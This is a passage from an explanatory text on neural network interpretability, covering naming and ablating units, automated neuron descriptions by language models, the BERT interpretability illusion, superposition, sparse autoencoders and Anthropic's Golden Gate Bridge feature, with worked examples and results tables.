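People therefore accepted the automatic name for a little over half of all the units in the last layer. But the raters saw only the strongest activations, and a name that fits those may not fit weaker ones. Some units also had two reasonable names. For example, the algorithm labelled one unit "chequered" and people labelled it "windows".

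### Single units and random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already questioned whether single units should be named in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They compared the pictures that most activated a single unit with those that scored highest on a random direction, a randomly weighted sum of all the units in a layer. In a network that read handwritten digits, one unit's top pictures shared a rounded lower stroke, but the top pictures for random directions also had strokes in common. The result was similar for AlexNet. They concluded that the meaning is in the layer as a whole rather than in its individual units.

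Their evidence was that the groups of pictures looked equally coherent to them. Network Dissection made it possible to test this by counting. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those units, chosen so that no information was lost. In the loan network, nodes A and B could similarly be replaced with C = A + B and D = A − B, and the formula 0.25 × C + 0.75 × D would produce the same credit scores.

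The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units, so random directions are less readable than units. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found a large drop in two versions of AlexNet, one trained on places and one on objects. They also retrained the top layers on the mixed units and reached an accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 51.9% for the original units, so a network can be much harder to read without being noticeably worse at its task.

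Zhou and colleagues may also have found why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between single units and random mixtures of units. A few top pictures can make almost any mixture look meaningful. The top pictures for one random mixture all seemed to show heads, but across the whole collection the mixture matched heads less well than the best single unit did.

The experiment compared units only with random mixtures of units, and carefully chosen mixtures might be more readable than either the units or the random mixtures. Many researchers now favour that view. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), for instance, describes a network's representations as made up of directions.

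### Whether the network needs its readable units

A unit can have a clear name and still make no difference to the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favoured one category of picture:

selectivity = (μ(max) − μ(rest)) / (μ(max) + μ(rest))

Here μ(max) is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most, and μ(rest) is its average activation for all other categories. A unit with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 has a selectivity of 0.8.

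Morcos and colleagues then switched off units one at a time to test whether losing selective units did more damage. In a network that read digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In one that classified small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Losing selective units did no extra damage in a larger network trained on ImageNet either. They concluded that a network may not need such units to perform well.

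Zhou, Sun, Bau and colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They accepted the result but argued that overall accuracy hides the damage done by removing a unit. They switched off a unit that responded to beds in a version of AlexNet that sorted pictures into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Even a 23-point loss in one of 365 categories lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

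More than half of the units in that layer, when switched off, lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one category. Picking the worst-hit of 365 categories exaggerates the effect, because with only 200 test pictures each, some will do worse by chance. But the affected categories were usually related to what the unit detected. Switching off a waterfall unit, for example, halved accuracy for waterfalls and also lowered it for fountains and hot springs. Switching off the ten most important units for a category lowered its accuracy by over 40% on average, while switching off random units had almost no effect.

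Both results can be true, because a unit can respond to a concept without being highly selective for any one category. A snow unit would be active for ski resorts, glaciers and mountain cabins, so it would be only modestly selective for any one of them, even if "snow" were an accurate name for it. Morcos and colleagues say they did not examine selectivity for features of this kind.

Ablation can also underestimate a unit's importance. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that other units may carry the same information, so removing one changes little. It adds that ablation can't show whether a network had to learn selective units in the first place. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from Leavitt and Morcos's training experiments that networks don't have to learn them, and that class selectivity in single nodes may be misleading. However, *On the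 special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters early in training, even if the finished network doesn't need it.

### Switching off the ski resort units

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues combined naming with ablation. They studied the 512 units of the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, of the original model, a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Instead of using hand-labelled pictures, they had a second network mark the objects in each picture, and the threshold kept the top 1% of activations. The units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One responded to aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar".

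Bau and colleagues ranked the units by how much switching each one off reduced the network's ability to recognise the scene "ski resort". The algorithm had matched the four most important units to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the effect of switching off several units at once. The ski resort test used equal numbers of ski resorts and other scenes, so guessing would score 50%.

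| Units switched off | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units were therefore almost enough to recognise a ski resort, and the network could barely recognise one without them. The pattern held for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced the network's accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average.

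A name from Network Dissection shows only that a unit's activation tends to coincide with a concept, which is roughly Harding's Information condition. The ablation adds evidence for the Use condition, but it doesn't prove that the snow unit matters because it detects snow, since switching the unit off also removes any other information it carries. Bau and colleagues also chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy and looked at the names afterwards, and many sets of names would have seemed reasonable for a ski resort.

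They avoided this problem in an experiment with a network that generates pictures of churches. This time they picked 20 units because their activations matched trees, then switched them off. As expected from the units' name, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed the same. The network also filled in the walls that the trees had hidden.

In another experiment, Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier then labelled it a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and those for beds, heads and sofas became more active where there were none. This looks like a case of units being wrong, but to meet Harding's condition of Misrepresentation, the researchers would also have had to correct those activations and see whether the label "ski resort" returned.

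### How a network processes created pictures

Activation maximisation produces pictures unlike any in the training data, so a network may not process them as it processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with Inception-V1, using units in the last layer because each stands for a known label. For each unit, they created a picture that maximised its activation. They then compared the activations this picture caused in every earlier layer with those caused by photographs with the same label.

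On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs with the same label, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between photographs with different labels. The created pictures scored close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network. In those layers, a created picture of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

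Some difference in the lowest layers is harmless, since a created picture may have odd colours and edges, but the difference in the middle layers is more serious because those layers are supposed to detect object parts. A created picture can therefore activate the "cat" unit strongly without showing how the network recognises real cats. The test covered only one network's last layer, where the correct names are known, so the pictures for hidden units could be better or worse.

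Geirhos and colleagues also proved that better pictures would not fully solve the problem. Knowing exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, doesn't guarantee a useful prediction of its activation on any other input. For example, node B reaches its maximum of 2 for the applicant with no income, a debt of 1 and a residence of 0. A node that computed −10 × income + 2 × debt − 10 × residence would reach the same maximum for that applicant. But for the refused applicant, B is 0.6 and the other node would be off.

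The proof concerns only the worst case, as does the theorem on relevance scores. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated pictures to suggest what a unit might do, then checking that suggestion with other methods, including real photographs.

### Whether larger models are easier to read

Network Dissection counted the concepts that a network had units for, and by that measure deeper networks were more readable. ResNet, the deepest of four designs, had units for the most concepts and AlexNet for the fewest. Tests with people have been less encouraging.

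Borowski and colleagues introduced a test in 2021 in which participants see the pictures that activate a unit most and least, then choose which of two new pictures activates it strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues used the test in 2023 on 80 units from each of nine models and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found a flaw in this test. They replaced the most activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, presumably because they could rule out the picture that resembled the least activating ones. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for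 ViT-B/32. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer does better, with a gain of about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

Colin and colleagues designed two tests that participants can't pass by elimination. The study used learned features, which are directions that another algorithm finds in a model's activations, because single units often respond to several unrelated things. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps, and one synthetic picture. In one test, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 377 people and about 13,400 answers.

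The six models were vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled pictures, and four were foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt. In the table, a location score of 50 is chance level, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were.

| Model | Training | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
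| ViT-B | Labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures only | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Pictures and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Pictures and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models were harder to interpret than ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labels. The kind of training appears to matter more than size. ViT-B did better than the smaller ViT-S on location and agreement, which suggests that size isn't the cause, though one pair of models is little evidence. Network Dissection had earlier found that networks trained without labels had relatively few units for objects, which fits this explanation. The pictures in Colin and colleagues' tests came from ImageNet, a labelled collection, and this may have favoured the models trained on labels.

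A model's readability did not correlate significantly with how well it classified pictures or outlined objects, but with only six models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Readability was better predicted by how concentrated a feature's activation was. Features active in one small area were easier to locate and describe than those spread across a scene, and DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, was much easier to read than DINOv2.

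People were also most confident when describing DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what the features were.

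## How one language model was used to describe another's neurons

Network Dissection could only name a unit after a concept on its list. A language model's neurons, as researchers usually call its nodes, may respond to things that no list would include, and there are too many for people to describe by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used another language model to describe the neurons. The original model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4, a far larger OpenAI model, wrote a short description of each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. These neurons lie in the blocks between the attention layers, and each has a separate activation for every token of a text.

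### From marked text to a score

The procedure has three steps, which a program repeats for every neuron:

1. Describe. The program runs 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and picks the 20 that activate the neuron most. GPT-4 receives excerpts with an activation from 0 to 10 beside each token, and writes a phrase such as "days of the week".
2. Predict. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some further text, and estimates how active the neuron will be at each token. It gives a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities.
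3. Score. The program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The formula for the score is:

r = Σ (a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (s − s̄)²)

Here a is the real activation at a token, s is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Suppose GPT-4 has described a neuron as responding to days of the week, and the new text is "See you on Friday morning":

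| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| See | 0 | 0 |
| you | 1 | 0 |
| on | 2 | 0 |
| Friday | 8 | 10 |
| morning | 4 | 0 |

The averages are 3 and 2, and the score is 50 / √(40 × 80) = 0.88. The score depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their scale, so predicting 5 for "Friday" instead of 10 would give the same score. An incomplete description can also score fairly well. If the real activations were 8 for both "Friday" and "morning" and 0 for the other words, the description would miss half of the neuron's activity and still score 0.61.

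Bills and colleagues also devised a more demanding score. While GPT-2 XL runs, they replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measure how much the model's output changes. They compare this with the change from fixing the neuron at its average activation. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, this score took too much computation to use widely, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

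### Scores for 307,200 neurons

Most of the descriptions scored poorly. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, report an average score of 0.151, with scores in most layers clustering near zero. OpenAI's summary, *language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, but adds that most of these neurons are not very interesting. Scores fell in the deeper layers, and they fell sharply when Bills and colleagues tried to describe neurons in larger models. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. GPT-4's descriptions improved when it had to think of possible counterexamples and revise the descriptions after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

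A low score doesn't show what went wrong. GPT-4 may have described the neuron badly or misapplied a good description. The neuron may also be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, so that no short phrase could fit it. To investigate this, Bills and colleagues started from random directions in layer 10 and alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it to fit its description. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, so the layer contains directions that are easier to describe than its neurons. But the procedure was designed to find high-scoring directions, and a high score doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses the direction.

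OpenAI acknowledges a similar gap in the descriptions of neurons, which cover what activates a neuron but not what the neuron then does. A neuron that responds to full stops might prepare the model to start the next word with a capital letter or help it count sentences.

### A BERT neuron with three apparent meanings

Two years earlier, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google had found a reason to distrust descriptions based on the texts that activate a neuron most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, using its activation at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as the Battle of Britain. The top sentences from a collection of novels described people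 pulling things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Each pattern was clear enough that anyone who had used only one collection would have had little reason to doubt it.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues judged sets of ten sentences from four collections. Two people looked at each set without knowing whether its sentences were the most activating or randomly selected.

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern |
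|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons, which Szegedy and colleagues had also reported for image networks.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language, so the highest activations in each come from different kinds of sentence. Node B in the loan network could mislead people in the same way. Its activation rises with debt and falls with income and residence. In a file of applicants with equal debts and residence, those who activate B most have the lowest incomes, so B would look like a detector of low income. If the applicants had equal incomes and residence instead, those who activate B most would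 have the largest debts, and B would look like a detector of debt although its formula is the same.

BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations across the whole layer. If one question about a song has an extreme activation, other questions about songs probably do too, and the top ten sentences will share a subject even if the neuron doesn't track that subject. Finally, people see patterns that may not be there. One annotator found patterns in just over half of the sets, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per set.

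The neurons did carry some meaning. In about a quarter of all pairings of a neuron with a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent within a single collection as the neuron's activation rose. This held in all four collections for just under 2% of the pairings. A person who reads only the top ten sentences is unlikely to notice such trends, because they span the whole range of activations.

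GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons could contain the same error. They are based on the top 20 excerpts from one body of text, and the scoring excerpts came from similar text, so a description could score highly even if the pattern it describes is found only in that kind of text.

### Testing the most confident descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored 0.8 or more, the best 0.6% by GPT-4's own measure. They first tested whether each neuron is active when, and only when, its description fits. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. Huang and colleagues also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered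 them. They checked the resulting sentences by hand.

On average, 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron it described, and 50% of the phrases that activated a neuron fitted its description. The "days of the week" neuron, for example, responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. A neuron for four-digit years responded to 1959 but not 2003.

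These error rates are high for the best descriptions available, but the test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had described only the strongest. The descriptions were also far better than those Huang and colleagues assigned to neurons at random, which predicted almost nothing.

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can get a perfect score from GPT-4. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten excerpts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, there is a 0.5% chance that any of the five random ones does, so the error would almost never affect the score. Huang and colleagues' test would detect the error, because GPT-3.5 would include "2001" among its examples.

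The second test checked whether changing the neurons changes what the model does. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, copying in its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. Huang and colleagues did this for descriptions that mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, which covered 27% of all neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the right tense and naming a country's capital.

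Huang and colleagues changed groups of neurons at once, starting with those whose descriptions best fitted the concept. On most tasks, this had no more effect than changing the same number of random neurons, though neurons for numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test sentences worked far better than using GPT-4's descriptions, so the model did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the descriptions had failed to identify them. The effective groups still contained hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

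A neuron might still matter in a task that nobody tried, but the claim "this neuron represents days of the week" needs more support than a high score. In Harding's terms, the first test showed that the best-described neurons carry some information about the concept, though less than their descriptions imply. The second gave little evidence that the model uses that information. It would be safer to claim that the neuron responds more strongly to some names of days than to most other words.

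The wording of the descriptions adds to the difficulty. More than 30% of them contain the vague phrase "related to". It is hard to say, for example, which foods are related to pizza. One neuron supposedly responds to "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate it. Huang and colleagues suggest that such explanations might be better written in a programming language.

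### Better descriptions and agents that run experiments

By 2024, automatic descriptions scored much higher. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. A version of GPT-4o-mini trained for the task wrote 25 candidate descriptions of each neuron, and the researchers kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. For one neuron, a description about official documents scored 0.01, while one about the letters "ab" in "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The model's neurons can have negative activations, so the researchers described each neuron's highest and lowest values separately. The work cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or $21,000 in total.

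Choi and colleagues compared the results with descriptions by a human expert. The expert, one of the researchers, spent six hours on 100 neurons and could revise each description after seeing its score.

| Model that predicted the activations | Automatic descriptions | Expert's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with instructions only | 0.38 | 0.34 |

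The automatic descriptions scored higher than people's with both predictors, whereas GPT-4's had been worse than people's in 2023. But the score of the same descriptions depended heavily on which model made the predictions. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained predictor may learn links between descriptions and activations that no human reader would see. The rise from 0.151 to 0.61 is also hard to interpret because the original model and the texts differed too. Unlike in GPT-2 XL, the average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose.

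Most of the test excerpts again activated the neurons strongly, so these scores don't resolve Huang and colleagues' objections. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active in texts unrelated to the Bible. They agree that a better score would penalise descriptions that are too broad.

An agent can look for such mistakes by running its own experiments. MAIA, which Atkinson and Feucht describe, is a version of GPT-4 that studies units in image models. It can look up the pictures that activate a unit most, generate new ones, edit them and record the results before deciding what to try next. If a unit responded to dogs, MAIA could generate a picture of a fluffy rug and check whether the unit responded to it too. Its developers tested it on artificial units whose correct descriptions they knew. Judges clearly preferred its descriptions to those of an earlier one-step method, and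 slightly preferred them to people's. Atkinson and Feucht object that the evaluation measured only how well descriptions predict activations, and did not test whether the units affect the model's output.

Other methods allow for neurons that need more than one phrase to describe. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives a single neuron or learned feature several descriptions. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several cooperating agents to describe neurons that respond to more than one concept.

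### The case for small groups of neurons

Many researchers responded to polysemantic neurons by looking for other units, mainly with sparse autoencoders, which learn new directions in a model's activations. Some recent work suggests they gave up on neurons too early. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a neuron active for both lenders and riversides may be responding to the word "bank". Nick Cammarata, who first had the idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons, argued in 2026 that much apparent polysemanticity comes from a neuron generalising across related patterns.

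In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons, called a circuit, that could make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". To test a circuit, they held everything outside it at its average activation and checked whether the model still preferred "have" to "has". They also held the circuit at its average activation and left the rest alone, which should remove the preference.

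A circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and a circuit of sparse autoencoder features needs roughly as many units. Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders partly because they measured the output of a whole block, where the neurons' activations are already mixed. Measuring each neuron before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with RelP, the method based on LRP's backward rules, which estimated each neuron's importance better than integrated gradients did. The sentences followed simple templates, with 40 test pairs for each of four types, so the result may not extend to freer text. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Arora and colleagues again found small sets of neurons, which handled the step from city to state, and changing these neurons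 changed the answer.

Arora and colleagues chose their tasks in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead ran ten million texts through Llama-3.1-8B and looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly mattered for the same predictions. They then tested these groups on new texts. One group has six neurons in six layers and makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model gives "essential" a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, the most probable next word is "crucial".

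The table shows how much several changes to those six layers altered the model's predictions after "an". The measure, KL divergence, is zero if the probability of every possible next word stays the same. Four neurons that matter for all kinds of text stayed on in the last two tests.

| Change to the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Switch off the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Switch off everything except the four general neurons | 3.15 |
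| Keep only the six neurons and the four general ones | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers accounted for nearly all of the layers' effect on this prediction. The group also passes a version of Huang and colleagues' first test. It was both necessary and sufficient in 20,339 texts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". It also mattered for most of a separate sample of 8,000 texts ending in "an".

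No single neuron in the group is essential. In a further test on 100 texts, with the rest of the six layers switched off, removing any one of the six neurons left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07. Removing one particular pair raised it to 0.65, and removing a third neuron raised it to 2.20. This redundancy may help to explain why Huang and colleagues never changed GPT-2 XL's behaviour by altering one neuron. It isn't a defence of GPT-4's descriptions, because Huang and colleagues also had little success when they altered large groups of neurons picked out by the descriptions. Some groups do depend on one neuron. In a group that copies names from earlier in a text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

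These results favor small groups of neurons over single neurons as units, but so far they cover a small part of what the model does. Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of new texts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They accounted for the contributions of at least 12 layers in 3.3% of new texts. Shilov and colleagues note that their search may have missed many groups, partly because it considered only the last token of each text.

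Shilov and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to describe the groups. Unlike GPT-4 in 2023, it was given the studied model's predictions with and without the neurons, so it could describe what a group does as well as what activates it. It classed 42.3% of the groups as completing common phrases such as "make up" and 2.9% as grammatical, though the grammatical groups covered 15.3% of the texts explained. Shilov and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' results and warn that these labels, too, may be inaccurate or too broad.

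## How learned features replaced single nodes

By the time researchers found those small groups of neurons, most of the field had already switched from studying single neurons to studying learned features, each a fixed pattern of activations across many neurons. The case for learned features starts from a theory about why single neurons often respond to unrelated things.

### Three features in two nodes

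According to the superposition hypothesis, set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network can store more features than it has nodes. A feature is a property of the input, such as a mention of a dog. Each feature has its own direction in the space of node activations, and because there are more directions than nodes, the directions have to share nodes.

Suppose two nodes have to store whether a text mentions a dog, a bridge or a tax. Unlike the nodes of the loan network, these can have negative activations. Each subject has its own direction, and the three are evenly spaced around a circle, with (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for bridges and (−0.5, −0.87) for taxes. If a text mentions two of the subjects, the nodes' activations are the sum of the two directions. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each node's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds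 the two results and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Text mentions | Node 1 | Node 2 | Dog reading | Bridge reading | Tax reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and bridge | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Node 1 changes with all three subjects, so no short name would fit it, yet the next layer identifies each subject correctly when it appears alone. A dog on its own also produces totals of −0.5 for bridges and for taxes. This leakage between features is called interference, and replacing negative totals with zero removes it when only one subject appears. When a dog and a bridge appear together, interference halves both of their totals, and when all three subjects appear, it reduces all three totals to zero.

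The arrangement is worthwhile only if the features are rare. If each of the three subjects appeared independently in 1% of texts, two or more would appear together in about 0.03% of them. A network that reserved one node for dogs and the other for bridges would miss tax, the third subject, in 1% of texts. But if each subject appeared in half of all texts, reserving nodes this way would give a slightly smaller squared error on average.

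*Toy Models of Superposition* reports the same pattern in small trained networks, which had to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, and at 90% they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A layer of n nodes has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have room for far more features.

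These networks were tiny and trained on artificial data, and the researchers consider it very unclear how much of what they found carries over to real models. They also had trouble defining a feature. Their working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to.

### A second model that rebuilds activations

If a model does store features in this way, researchers need to recover the directions from its activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained on the activations of one layer of the original model. In 2023, a team at Anthropic and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to small language models. For each token, the autoencoder does two things:

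1. It turns the layer's list of activations, x, into a much longer list, z, with one number for each learned feature. Nearly all of these numbers are zero.
2. It multiplies each feature's direction by the feature's number and adds up the results, which gives x̂, a rebuilt version of x.

In symbols:

z = max(0, W(enc) x + b(enc))

x̂ = W(dec) z + b(dec)

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b. Each column of W(dec) is the direction of one learned feature, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises the average of this quantity:

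‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z(j)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the activations of all the features, so it favours descriptions that use few of them. Without it, the autoencoder could copy every activation perfectly using two features per node, one for positive values and one for negative, but these features would provide no new information about the model. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep only the k most active features.

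In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of typical size for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It had 73,728 features, 32 times the number of activations in the layer. With about 160 features active at a time, one dictionary design reproduced 85% of the variation in the activations. No feature captures the other 15%, so descriptions of the features leave it unexplained.

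The second term also distorts the features. For a text that mentions only a dog, a λ of 0.2 lowers the best activation of the dog feature from 1 to 0.9, so the rebuilt activations are 10% too weak. For a text that mentions a dog and a bridge, two separate features would add 2 to the sum, while a single "dog and bridge" feature would add 1. If the two subjects often appear together, training may therefore produce the combined feature, even though the original model stores them separately.

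### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known learned feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic described the feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May of that year. They trained three autoencoders on a middle layer of the model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active at a typical token, and together they reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

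One feature in the largest dictionary was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian or several other languages. It was also active for photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. Strong activity corresponded closely to the bridge, but weak activity did so less closely.

The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its highest observed activation while the model answered questions. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally said that it was an AI and had none, but with the feature turned up, it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic let the public try this version for a day. When someone asked it how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

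The feature's response to a range of languages and to photographs is good evidence for Harding's first condition, Information, because a detector for one English phrase would not have responded to them. The evidence for Use is weaker. Turning the feature up to ten times its maximum showed that later layers respond to this direction in a way that fits its name, which Huang and colleagues had failed to show for GPT-4's descriptions of neurons. But the feature never reaches that level in normal operation. Harding's test would be to remove the feature when it is active at ordinary strength and check whether the model gets worse at questions about the bridge but not at others.

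The experiment nearly meets the Misrepresentation condition. The researchers activated the feature in conversations unrelated to the bridge, and Claude answered as if they were about it, so the feature can fail to match the text. To meet the condition, the researchers would have had to find a mistake Claude made on its own, such as taking another red bridge for the Golden Gate, and correct it by changing the feature.

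### Random networks and random dictionaries

A famous feature may not be typical, and nobody can check 34 million by hand, so researchers have language models describe and score the features, as GPT-4 did for neurons. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, examined these scores with the test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on heatmaps. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. Another language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge which texts had the correct words marked.

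In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained originals, but the gap was wider for the smallest model. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced every word with new random numbers each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still treats a word similarly each time the word appears. One feature of a random network responded to "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Such a feature may correctly describe what little the random network does, so the result is less damaging to autoencoders than to the scores. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which the average score did not show. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

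Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the autoencoder and left the original model unchanged. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random values, and in another they fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. In a third, called soft-frozen, the directions could move during training, but only within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. The editing test in the table measures whether changing features can make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in while it still outputs French as the language Parisians speak.

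| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Random directions | Random activation weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

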